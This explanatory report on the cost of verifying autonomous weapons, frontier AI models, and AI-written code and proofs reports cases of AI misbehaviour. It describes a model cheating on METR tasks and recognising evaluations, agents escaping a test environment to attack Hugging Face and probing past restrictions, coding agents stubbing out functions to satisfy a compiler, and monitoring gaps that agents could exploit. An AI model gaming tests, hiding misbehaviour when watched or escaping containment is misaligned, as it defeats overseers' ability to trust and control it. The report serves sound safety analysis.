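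A strict rule would therefore put most of the burden on states that obey it, since a less careful state could sign the same treaty and just declare its weapons reliable. In September, In den Bosch ran into a related problem with the December draft, which asked governments to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon understand its capabilities and limits. He changed this to ensuring that the weapon can be understood because, he said, "an understanding is difficult to ensure".

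Rivals could also cooperate to reduce the cost of testing. None of them wants friendly fire or an accidental war, so they could agree on what a realistic test should include, such as jamming, decoys and civilians near the target, while keeping their results secret. Better methods would save each of them money and might prevent accidents. However, a good method for finding faults in one's own weapons may also help find them in the enemy's, which limits the benefit. A shared standard also would not show whether anyone had followed it.

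### Rules that outsiders can check

A treaty could instead regulate what a weapon attacks. For humanitarian reasons, the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Unlike a tank, a bus can stop being a military target, for example if it carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. The ICRC's rule would also be easier to check, because investigators can often establish what a weapon hit even when they can't reconstruct how it chose its target.

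To establish a violation, inspectors would have to rule out that a human decided to attack, since an operator may lawfully attack enemy soldiers with a remote-controlled drone. A treaty could help by requiring a sealed record for every attack on people and presuming a violation if the state cannot produce one. Attacks on tanks and missiles would need no record, which would reduce the cost and the amount of sensitive data to keep.

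Outside observers can also partly check compliance with limits on area, duration and number of attacks. The December draft suggests such limits to control a weapon's effects. If a state may use autonomous guns only within two kilometres of its bases, satellites can spot a gun outside that area without anyone reading its software. But a rule based on location also prevents states from using well-tested weapons in other places where they would have behaved properly.

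### A ban that nobody can fully verify

States could also ban autonomous weapons without being able to check every case. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on fragments that X-rays can't detect and on blinding lasers have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. Private groups monitor the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. A ban on autonomous weapons could require soldiers to refuse to use them, and would make it harder for a government to develop them openly.

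How much verification a ban on autonomous weapons needs depends on the standard. In the 1970s, the United States wanted to be very sure of detecting violations large enough to matter militarily, but accepted that it might miss small ones. The Reagan administration later demanded a very high probability, or certainty, of detecting any violation. The ban could not meet Reagan's standard, but Gubrud and Altmann think it could meet the earlier one. In their view, powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which a state could hardly conceal. A state that kept its tests small enough to hide would not know how well its weapons worked, so the need for extensive testing would help to enforce the ban.

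This argument has a gap, because a state could openly test almost the same weapon as a semi-autonomous one, with an operator pressing a button in each trial. It could do much of the remaining work in simulation, where satellites could not detect it. Detection also does not guarantee compliance. The Congressional Budget Office notes that American intelligence discovered several questionable Soviet activities, including the construction of a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the Soviet Union was often unwilling to change its behaviour.

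The older bans may also have lasted because armies gave up little by accepting them. Blinding lasers were never likely to decide a war, whereas Gubrud and Altmann themselves expect some autonomous weapons to have high military value. Landmines are useful to a country that fears invasion, and The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters article, reports that European states have recently left the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia. A ban limited to weapons that target people would be more likely to last than a complete one, because armies could keep their automatic defences against missiles and drones and would have less to gain by cheating.

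## Frontier AI models and the evidence for releasing them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Once a developer connects it to tools and lets it work unattended, it becomes an autonomous system that can write software, search the web and run experiments. A frontier model is a very large neural network, so its developers cannot tell what it will do by examining it, just as inspectors cannot tell what an armed drone will do by looking at it. No authority certifies these models before release, so developers decide whether to release them, mostly using evidence they collected themselves.

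### What takes the place of a certificate

Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best, for example whether it can find an unknown flaw in a well-defended computer system. Alignment tests examine what it tends to do, such as whether it follows its instructions or deceives the people supervising it. Developers publish the results in a document called a system card, sometimes with a summary by an outside evaluator such as METR, an American non-profit.

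Company policies link evaluation results to decisions about whether to proceed. All the policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include capability evaluations and conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in the ability to improve AI.

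A system card reports findings, while a safety case must use them to argue that a system is safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Safety engineers have criticised the safety cases that followed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that most of them justify only the release of a finished model. It argues that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. It also criticises a published template about cyberattacks for linking evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence is enough.

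### "Cannot" and "will not"

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and worries about one harm, that the model will shut down a hospital's computers, either for a criminal or on its own initiative. If the model is weak, the safety case can claim that it is unable to do this:

- The hardest step in such an attack would take a skilled person about a week.
- The model attempted 50 related tasks that take a skilled person a day, and completed none.
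- The testers drew out the model's full ability by giving it good tools, many attempts and a version without safety filters.

The inference rule is that a model that fails at the easier tasks will fail at a harder one of the same kind. The 50 failures alone would not be enough, because by the formula for failure-free testing they rule out only a success rate above 6%, and a much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can run the model 1,000 times. The case therefore depends on the harder task taking a week's work when the easier ones take a day.

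A year later, the developer has a model that completes 30 of the 50 tasks. The second claim is now false, and more testing cannot make it true. The developer must instead argue that the model will not cause the harm because it refuses such requests, other software blocks them, or it does not tend to attack anyone unprompted.

Showing that an AI model will not carry out an attack is much harder than showing that it cannot. A model without the ability cannot carry out the attack in any circumstances, including those nobody thought to test. If the model has the ability, the developer has to show that no circumstance will lead it to attack. Suppose that 10,000 test conversations produce no harmful action. If they resemble real use, the rate of harmful actions is below 3 in 10,000 conversations, at 95% confidence. With 10 million conversations a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 harmful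 ones daily.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, is examining a real argument of this kind at OpenAI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
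4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Each of the later claims partly makes up for a weakness in the one before it. A model that recognises evaluations could satisfy the second claim without being safe, so the third covers its behaviour in real work. But a clean record at work means little if nobody would have noticed an attempt, so the fourth is also necessary. The case for the weak model needed no such claims, because it was enough to show that the model failed at a day's work.

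The change from one argument to the other is already under way. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it focused on capability because it considered capability the more important limit on a catastrophic loss of control, but it expected alignment to become more important as capability grew. Two months later, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity, which made it hard to argue that the model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

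### Long tasks need long baselines

Even a claim that a model can't do something requires a reliable measurement of what it can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. METR fits a curve to the results, and the horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success falls to 50%.

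METR needs tasks roughly as long as the time horizon it wants to measure, because tasks that a model nearly always completes are little help in locating it. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task set.

Longer tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. Suppose METR pays people $100 an hour to attempt 100 tasks, with three attempts at each. If each attempt takes 16 hours, wages come to $480,000. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, the tasks would have to be eight times as long a year later, and wages would be $3.84 million. The actual cost would probably rise faster, since more people would fail or give up on a task that takes 128 hours.

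In November 2026, METR added some tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended. It also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the results useful. Testers therefore cannot yet hand evaluation design, the most labour-intensive part of their work, to the models they are testing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

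Cheating makes the measurements less certain still. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade, and METR detected this more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
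|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the hospital example, a week-long step would probably be beyond the model if judged by the first figure, but easily within reach if judged by the last. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

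Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work, where tasks are messier. He cites OpenAI's internal data, which show that the length of task models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, developers who base safety cases on benchmarks take precautions before they need to. But some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer, resemble benchmarks more than office work, because the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has succeeded.

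Safety filters can instead lower a model's score. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report from Tamindir, describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis tested models on long professional tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, completing 12% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra came third. When SemiAnalysis left out the three fields in which filters had blocked some of the work, Astra came first. Testing a model's public version can therefore understate what someone could do by getting past the filters, and outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test any other version.

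### Models that recognise a test

Alignment tests can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 99% of tests and never does it in those. In 10,000 tests, only about 100 would go unrecognised, and there is a 90% chance that none of those would reveal the problem. The testers would then report a rate below 3 in 10,000, when the true rate is 10 in 10,000. More of the same tests would eventually expose the problem, but not if the model recognised every test.

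METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Because the model's cheating was fairly open and OpenAI had detected and reported it, METR took it as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A clean result can therefore mean either that training has made a model safer or that it has made the model better at hiding misbehaviour. METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

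*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes two precautions that OpenAI has suggested. Developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and hold a model back if the rate exceeds a set limit. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it in training. Otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well with the grader and conceals its real plan.

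### Tests that do harm

To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to give it the chance to try. In July 2026, AI agents whose cybersecurity skills OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reports that in another internal evaluation, a model kept looking for ways around its restrictions when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

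Waymo also collected evidence at some risk to the public, but a taxi company can limit that risk by starting with a few cars in one city. An agent that reaches the internet is not confined to one place. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and isolated its test environments more strictly. It says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new requirements have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

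Isolation also makes the evidence less relevant. Testing a model without internet access does not show how it would behave with access, although many customers will use it that way. Developers can imitate websites and other services inside the test environment, but a poor imitation makes it easier for the model to recognise the test.

Isolation is not easy to verify either. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not confirmed this when they reported in October.

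### What developers spend, and what they would need

Nobody has published full accounts of what it costs to evaluate a frontier model, but some of the inputs are public:

| Work | Reported effort |
|---|---|
| METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before release | Access for 10 business days, five tasks, no payment |
| METR's study of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic | 11 weeks |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Six people for four months |
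| OpenAI's monitoring of its own models | About 20% of the computing used to run the models it monitors |

Running the tests is fairly cheap. SemiAnalysis spent between $16 and $54 per task on the three leading models, and at those prices METR's 1,000 runs would cost $16,000 to $54,000. Skilled people cost more than the runs. Apollo's team will put in two person-years, which would cost $600,000 at an assumed $300,000 per person-year.

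These sums are still small compared with the cost of training. If a training run cost $1 billion, Apollo's work would add 0.06%, and the most thorough audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, at several million dollars a year, would add less than 1%. Measured by spending, the cost ratio is therefore below 0.01, compared with about 9 for the first seL4 proof.

Monitoring is by far the largest item. Software examines a model's internal activity as the model works and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes and expects them to stop the activity if they can't rule out a violation within another 30, though a fast agent can do a great deal in that hour. Monitoring is mainly a safeguard, so an accountant might leave it out of the cost of certification, but it also supplies evidence for a safety case, including for the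 third of Apollo's claims.

None of this spending would buy a certificate like the one for an airliner's flight computers, which comes from a process backed by decades of safe flights. A "cannot" argument might need a few million dollars' worth of new human baselines each year, for as long as it remained true. Nobody knows what would be enough for a "will not" argument. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

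### Replacing tests with proofs

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

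For an AI that controls a town's water pumps, the world model would contain equations for flow and pressure in the pipes, and the specification might set a minimum pressure at every tap. Proving that the AI meets this specification may be feasible, much as engineers might one day prove that ACAS Xu avoids collisions over a whole encounter. Test recognition would no longer be a problem, because the proof would cover every situation in the world model, whether or not the AI classifies it as a test.

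The world model for a general-purpose assistant would have to include the people who read its answers and what they do next. Nobody has turned "does not help anyone cause serious harm" into a formula. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model or measure accurately enough. Supporters of formal verification hope that AI will help to write the world models. That would lower the cost of producing them, but people would still have to check each model's accuracy, which may be the hardest thing to check.

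The proposal therefore looks most promising for narrow systems, or for a small part of a large one. For example, a developer could try to prove that a test environment has no route to the internet. Methods already exist for proving such claims about ordinary software, though the proof would not show what the model inside would try to do.

### Decisions to wait

OpenAI delayed its work several times in 2026 because it did not have enough evidence that the work was safe. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face and the first signs that Astra might reach the Critical level, it paused some reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

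On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to IT之家's Chinese report, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that month. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A test result apparently stopped this release before anyone outside the company was harmed.

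On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to Bu's article for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents would cover training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each of them could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if staff did not respond to a serious alert in time.

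The proposal answers part of the criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by moving the safety case from the end of development to an earlier stage. The dissenting report should also make it harder for a team to collect only favourable evidence. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and everyone with a veto works for a company that loses money when a run stops. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now uses safety cases and that its new requirements slow the release of models.

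Competition makes such delays hard to sustain. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework has had a related clause since 2025, which AiNews reports lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer has such a clause, one such release can allow all the others to loosen their requirements.

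The rule for weapons, which compares certification time with a weapon's useful life, helps explain why the delays were short. If a model stays among the best for four months, an 11-day pause uses up about 9% of that time, while waiting for an assessment as long as Apollo's would use up all of it. A company that fears its rivals will therefore accept evidence it can gather in days or weeks and run longer studies alongside development.

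On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on common capability thresholds and that each show it has sufficient safeguards before crossing one. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause as a reason for common standards. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

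OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. A value of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity requires no human baselines, which would save much of the cost of METR's method. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, and that the company did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said the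 decision had nothing to do with safety incidents.

### Who checks, and who pays

Outside evaluators still depend on the companies they evaluate. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's text. METR says the approval requirement did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any based on confidential information. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

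METR gained much deeper access at Anthropic in the autumn, including to training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Arms inspectors face the same trade-off between transparency and security.

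The study also left open who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings together with Anthropic's policy and came to her own conclusion that AI had already sped up research enough to cross one of the policy's thresholds. METR had said that its earlier tests on Opus 5.5 were not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic both wrote the policy and interprets it, whereas an airline regulator would have to rule on such a question.

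In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues it falls well short of the promise. The assessors work on short projects, cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and can speak only to certain staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and three safety researchers whom the company had recently fired say the arrangement makes it easy to hide things. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals limit its conclusions.

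OpenAI presents these agreements as part of its commitments under a White House accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so it carries no legal penalty for a company that fails its audit.

Binding law requires less evidence than the accord's wording might suggest. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before release. The EU's act goes further by allowing the European Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model,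 and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Unlike Apollo and METR, the Commission's experts would not have to negotiate for access, but they would still need tests that the models do not recognise.

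## Code and mathematics produced by AI agents, and who checks them

Even if nobody can certify a frontier model, people can check each piece of work it produces before relying on it. The time these checks take varies widely. In May 2026, a programmer used existing tests to check an AI-written program of more than half a million lines within days. Mathematicians were still trying to follow a proof from OpenAI almost two months after its release.

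### A program rewritten in 11 days

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version by hand in a year. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, and many of its bugs came from memory mistakes, such as reading memory after releasing it. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to move Bun to Rust. About 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude, working at once, did it in 11 days for about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in presenting the work favorably, but outsiders can examine the result. Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs that it already runs on the new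 version.

Sumner combined several checks. Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through. At least two other agents reviewed the code each agent wrote. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. The next check was Bun's existing test suite, which on Linux has 60,624 tests that make almost 1.4 million comparisons between what Bun does and what it should do.

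The tests check Bun's external behavior, so they work the same way whatever language Bun is written in. In effect, the old program served as the specification for the new one, much as the original table did for the ACAS Xu networks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner also had to watch for agents that satisfied a check without doing the work. When he told them to get the code to compile, they at first replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Before he accepted the final version, he confirmed that the tests were really running and that none were skipped.

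The new program passed every test but broke things that had worked before. Sumner counts 19 such regressions. One involved assertions, the checks that programmers insert in code to catch their own mistakes. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of a program, but Rust drops some assertions from the version that goes to users. One of the assertions Rust dropped from Bun contained code that added a file to a list, so the developers' version added the file but the released version didn't. Another regression came from a placeholder that an agent never replaced. It cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

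The tests had also missed many bugs in the old program, since the first Rust version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. One test failed because the new program was better. It required Bun to give up on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version used less memory and could read the file.

Checking the port cost little because Bun's developers had already spent years on the tests, and that work was not counted in the port's cost. A new program has no old version to compare it with. Mistakes were also tolerable, since users could report them and the developers fixed all 19. An authority certifying flight software would ask how many bugs remain undiscovered. The 60,624 tests can't be used to estimate that number, because developers chose them rather than sampling at random from real use.

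### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in the language Lean.

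OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also corrected 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half the results had been released without full verification.

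Few people can judge such work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one with a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a formal proof, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

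About 216 main results are in that position. If an expert needed a 40-hour week to check each one, checking them all would take more than four person-years, or 13 hours of expert time for every hour the model spent. The 40-hour figure is only an assumption, and an unclear paper could take far longer. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

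OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company took advice from an independent group of mathematicians on how to release the results. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified results first. Doing so would have taken OpenAI little effort and saved its readers a good deal of work.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, sees the same problem across the sciences. Writing a plausible paper used to take so much time and expertise that the effort kept out a lot of unreliable work. AI has removed much of that effort without making checking comparably easier. Every reader who wants to check a paper also has to reconstruct its argument, whereas the author writes it only once. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" beside each paper, a diagram that lists its claims, evidence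 and assumptions and shows which supports which. A blueprint resembles a safety case. It would move some of the work of checking back to the author, though authors could still publish clear blueprints of bad arguments.

### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof spares readers most of this labour. Anyone can run the checker again, and if it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the assumptions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* gives the company's figures of 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it. Checking took about a fifth as much machine time as finding the solution, whereas the first seL4 proof took nine times as much effort as the kernel. The comparison is loose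 because OpenAI's product was itself a proof.

Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a delivery robot never sets out without enough charge for its trip, and states that the charge in the battery minus the charge the trip needs is at least 0. If these quantities are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The checker will therefore accept the statement for every trip, including one that needs 5 units when the battery holds 3, and the robot will stop partway despite a valid proof. An engineer who knows Lean would instead state that the trip needs no more charge than the battery holds.

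The written explanation that accompanies a formal proof needs its own check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0 instead of the correct value, 1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the checker accepted the result. A user who saw only that the checker had accepted it would conclude that the original proof was right.

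Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the formal proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One step in the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives (repeated rates of change) of another function. The closest formal version needs five, which makes it a weaker result. Elsewhere, the formal proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the theorem but not yet on the paper's explanation, which they need if they want to use its ideas elsewhere.

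In theory, no general method can eliminate the mismatch between words and code. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is even harder than Turing's problem of deciding whether any given program will stop. Their result concerns the worst case, and an author who learns that a sentence is ambiguous can rewrite it.

The amount people have to read may also be modest. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites Kallel and El Louadi, who studied another release of AI-written results and found that the statements a person must audit are a small fraction of the formal proof. But the auditor needs to know both the mathematics and the formal language.

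Proof checkers can't determine whether a result is new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented selected results on long-standing problems earlier in 2026. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Experts can take a long time to check a long argument themselves. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it, and they first want to be convinced that it is correct. If they read ten pages a day, one reading would take each of them more than five months of work.

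### When people's hours run out

Catalini and colleagues make this kind of shortage the centre of their economic model. Besides people's limited hours, the cost of verifying depends on how long they must wait to learn whether a decision was good. The costs of automating and verifying sort work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
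| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The Bun port is in the safe industrial zone because of its tests. A manuscript that has no formal proof and that nobody is willing to read is in the runaway risk zone if anyone builds on it. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will deploy unverified work in that zone because it is profitable.

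At a hypothetical accounting firm, a qualified person prepares a tax return for $400 and makes no mistakes. An AI agent does it for $150, but 5% of its returns contain a serious mistake, which costs the firm $2,000 and the customer another $6,000. A qualified person can find any such mistake in two hours, at a cost of $200.

| Who prepares the return | Cost to the firm | Average loss to the customer | Total |
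|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $400 | $0 | $400 |
| The agent, and a person checks it | $350 | $0 | $350 |
| The agent, unchecked | $250 | $300 | $550 |

Skipping the check saves the firm $100 on each return but raises the total cost by $200. Catalini and colleagues call the harm that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality and want liability rules that make firms pay for it. If this firm had to cover the customer's loss, an unchecked return would cost it $550, so it would check.

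The firm skips the check whenever checking costs more (here $200) than the average loss it expects to bear itself (here $100). The agent's price does not affect that decision, but a cheaper agent increases the amount of work to check. Ten qualified people who each work 1,600 hours a year can check 8,000 returns. If the agent's price falls to $15 and orders rise to 80,000, they can check only a tenth of them. In the model, this proportion is the "verifiable share", and it shrinks as automation gets cheaper.

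The example assumes that someone must spend two hours checking every return, which is often untrue. A firm that only wants to know the mistake rate can check a random sample. If 300 returns contain no serious mistake, the formula for failure-free testing gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Checking them costs $60,000, or 75 cents for each of the 80,000 returns, and the sample would be no larger for 8 million. At a rate of 1%, mistakes would cost the firm and customer together an average of $80 per return, less than the $200 it costs to check one, so it would make sense for both to leave most returns unchecked. Sampling is of little use, however, when one mistake could be ruinous, when the agent changes every month, or when it behaves differently under inspection.

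Software can also do the checking, as the Bun tests and Lean do. People write the tests or the formal statement once and can use them on any number of attempts. For work with a precise specification, the hours people spend on verification then no longer depend on the amount of output. Catalini and colleagues allow for this. They recommend investing heavily in verification tools and treating them as a public good, but expect that without such an effort, the cost of automation will fall faster than the cost of verification.

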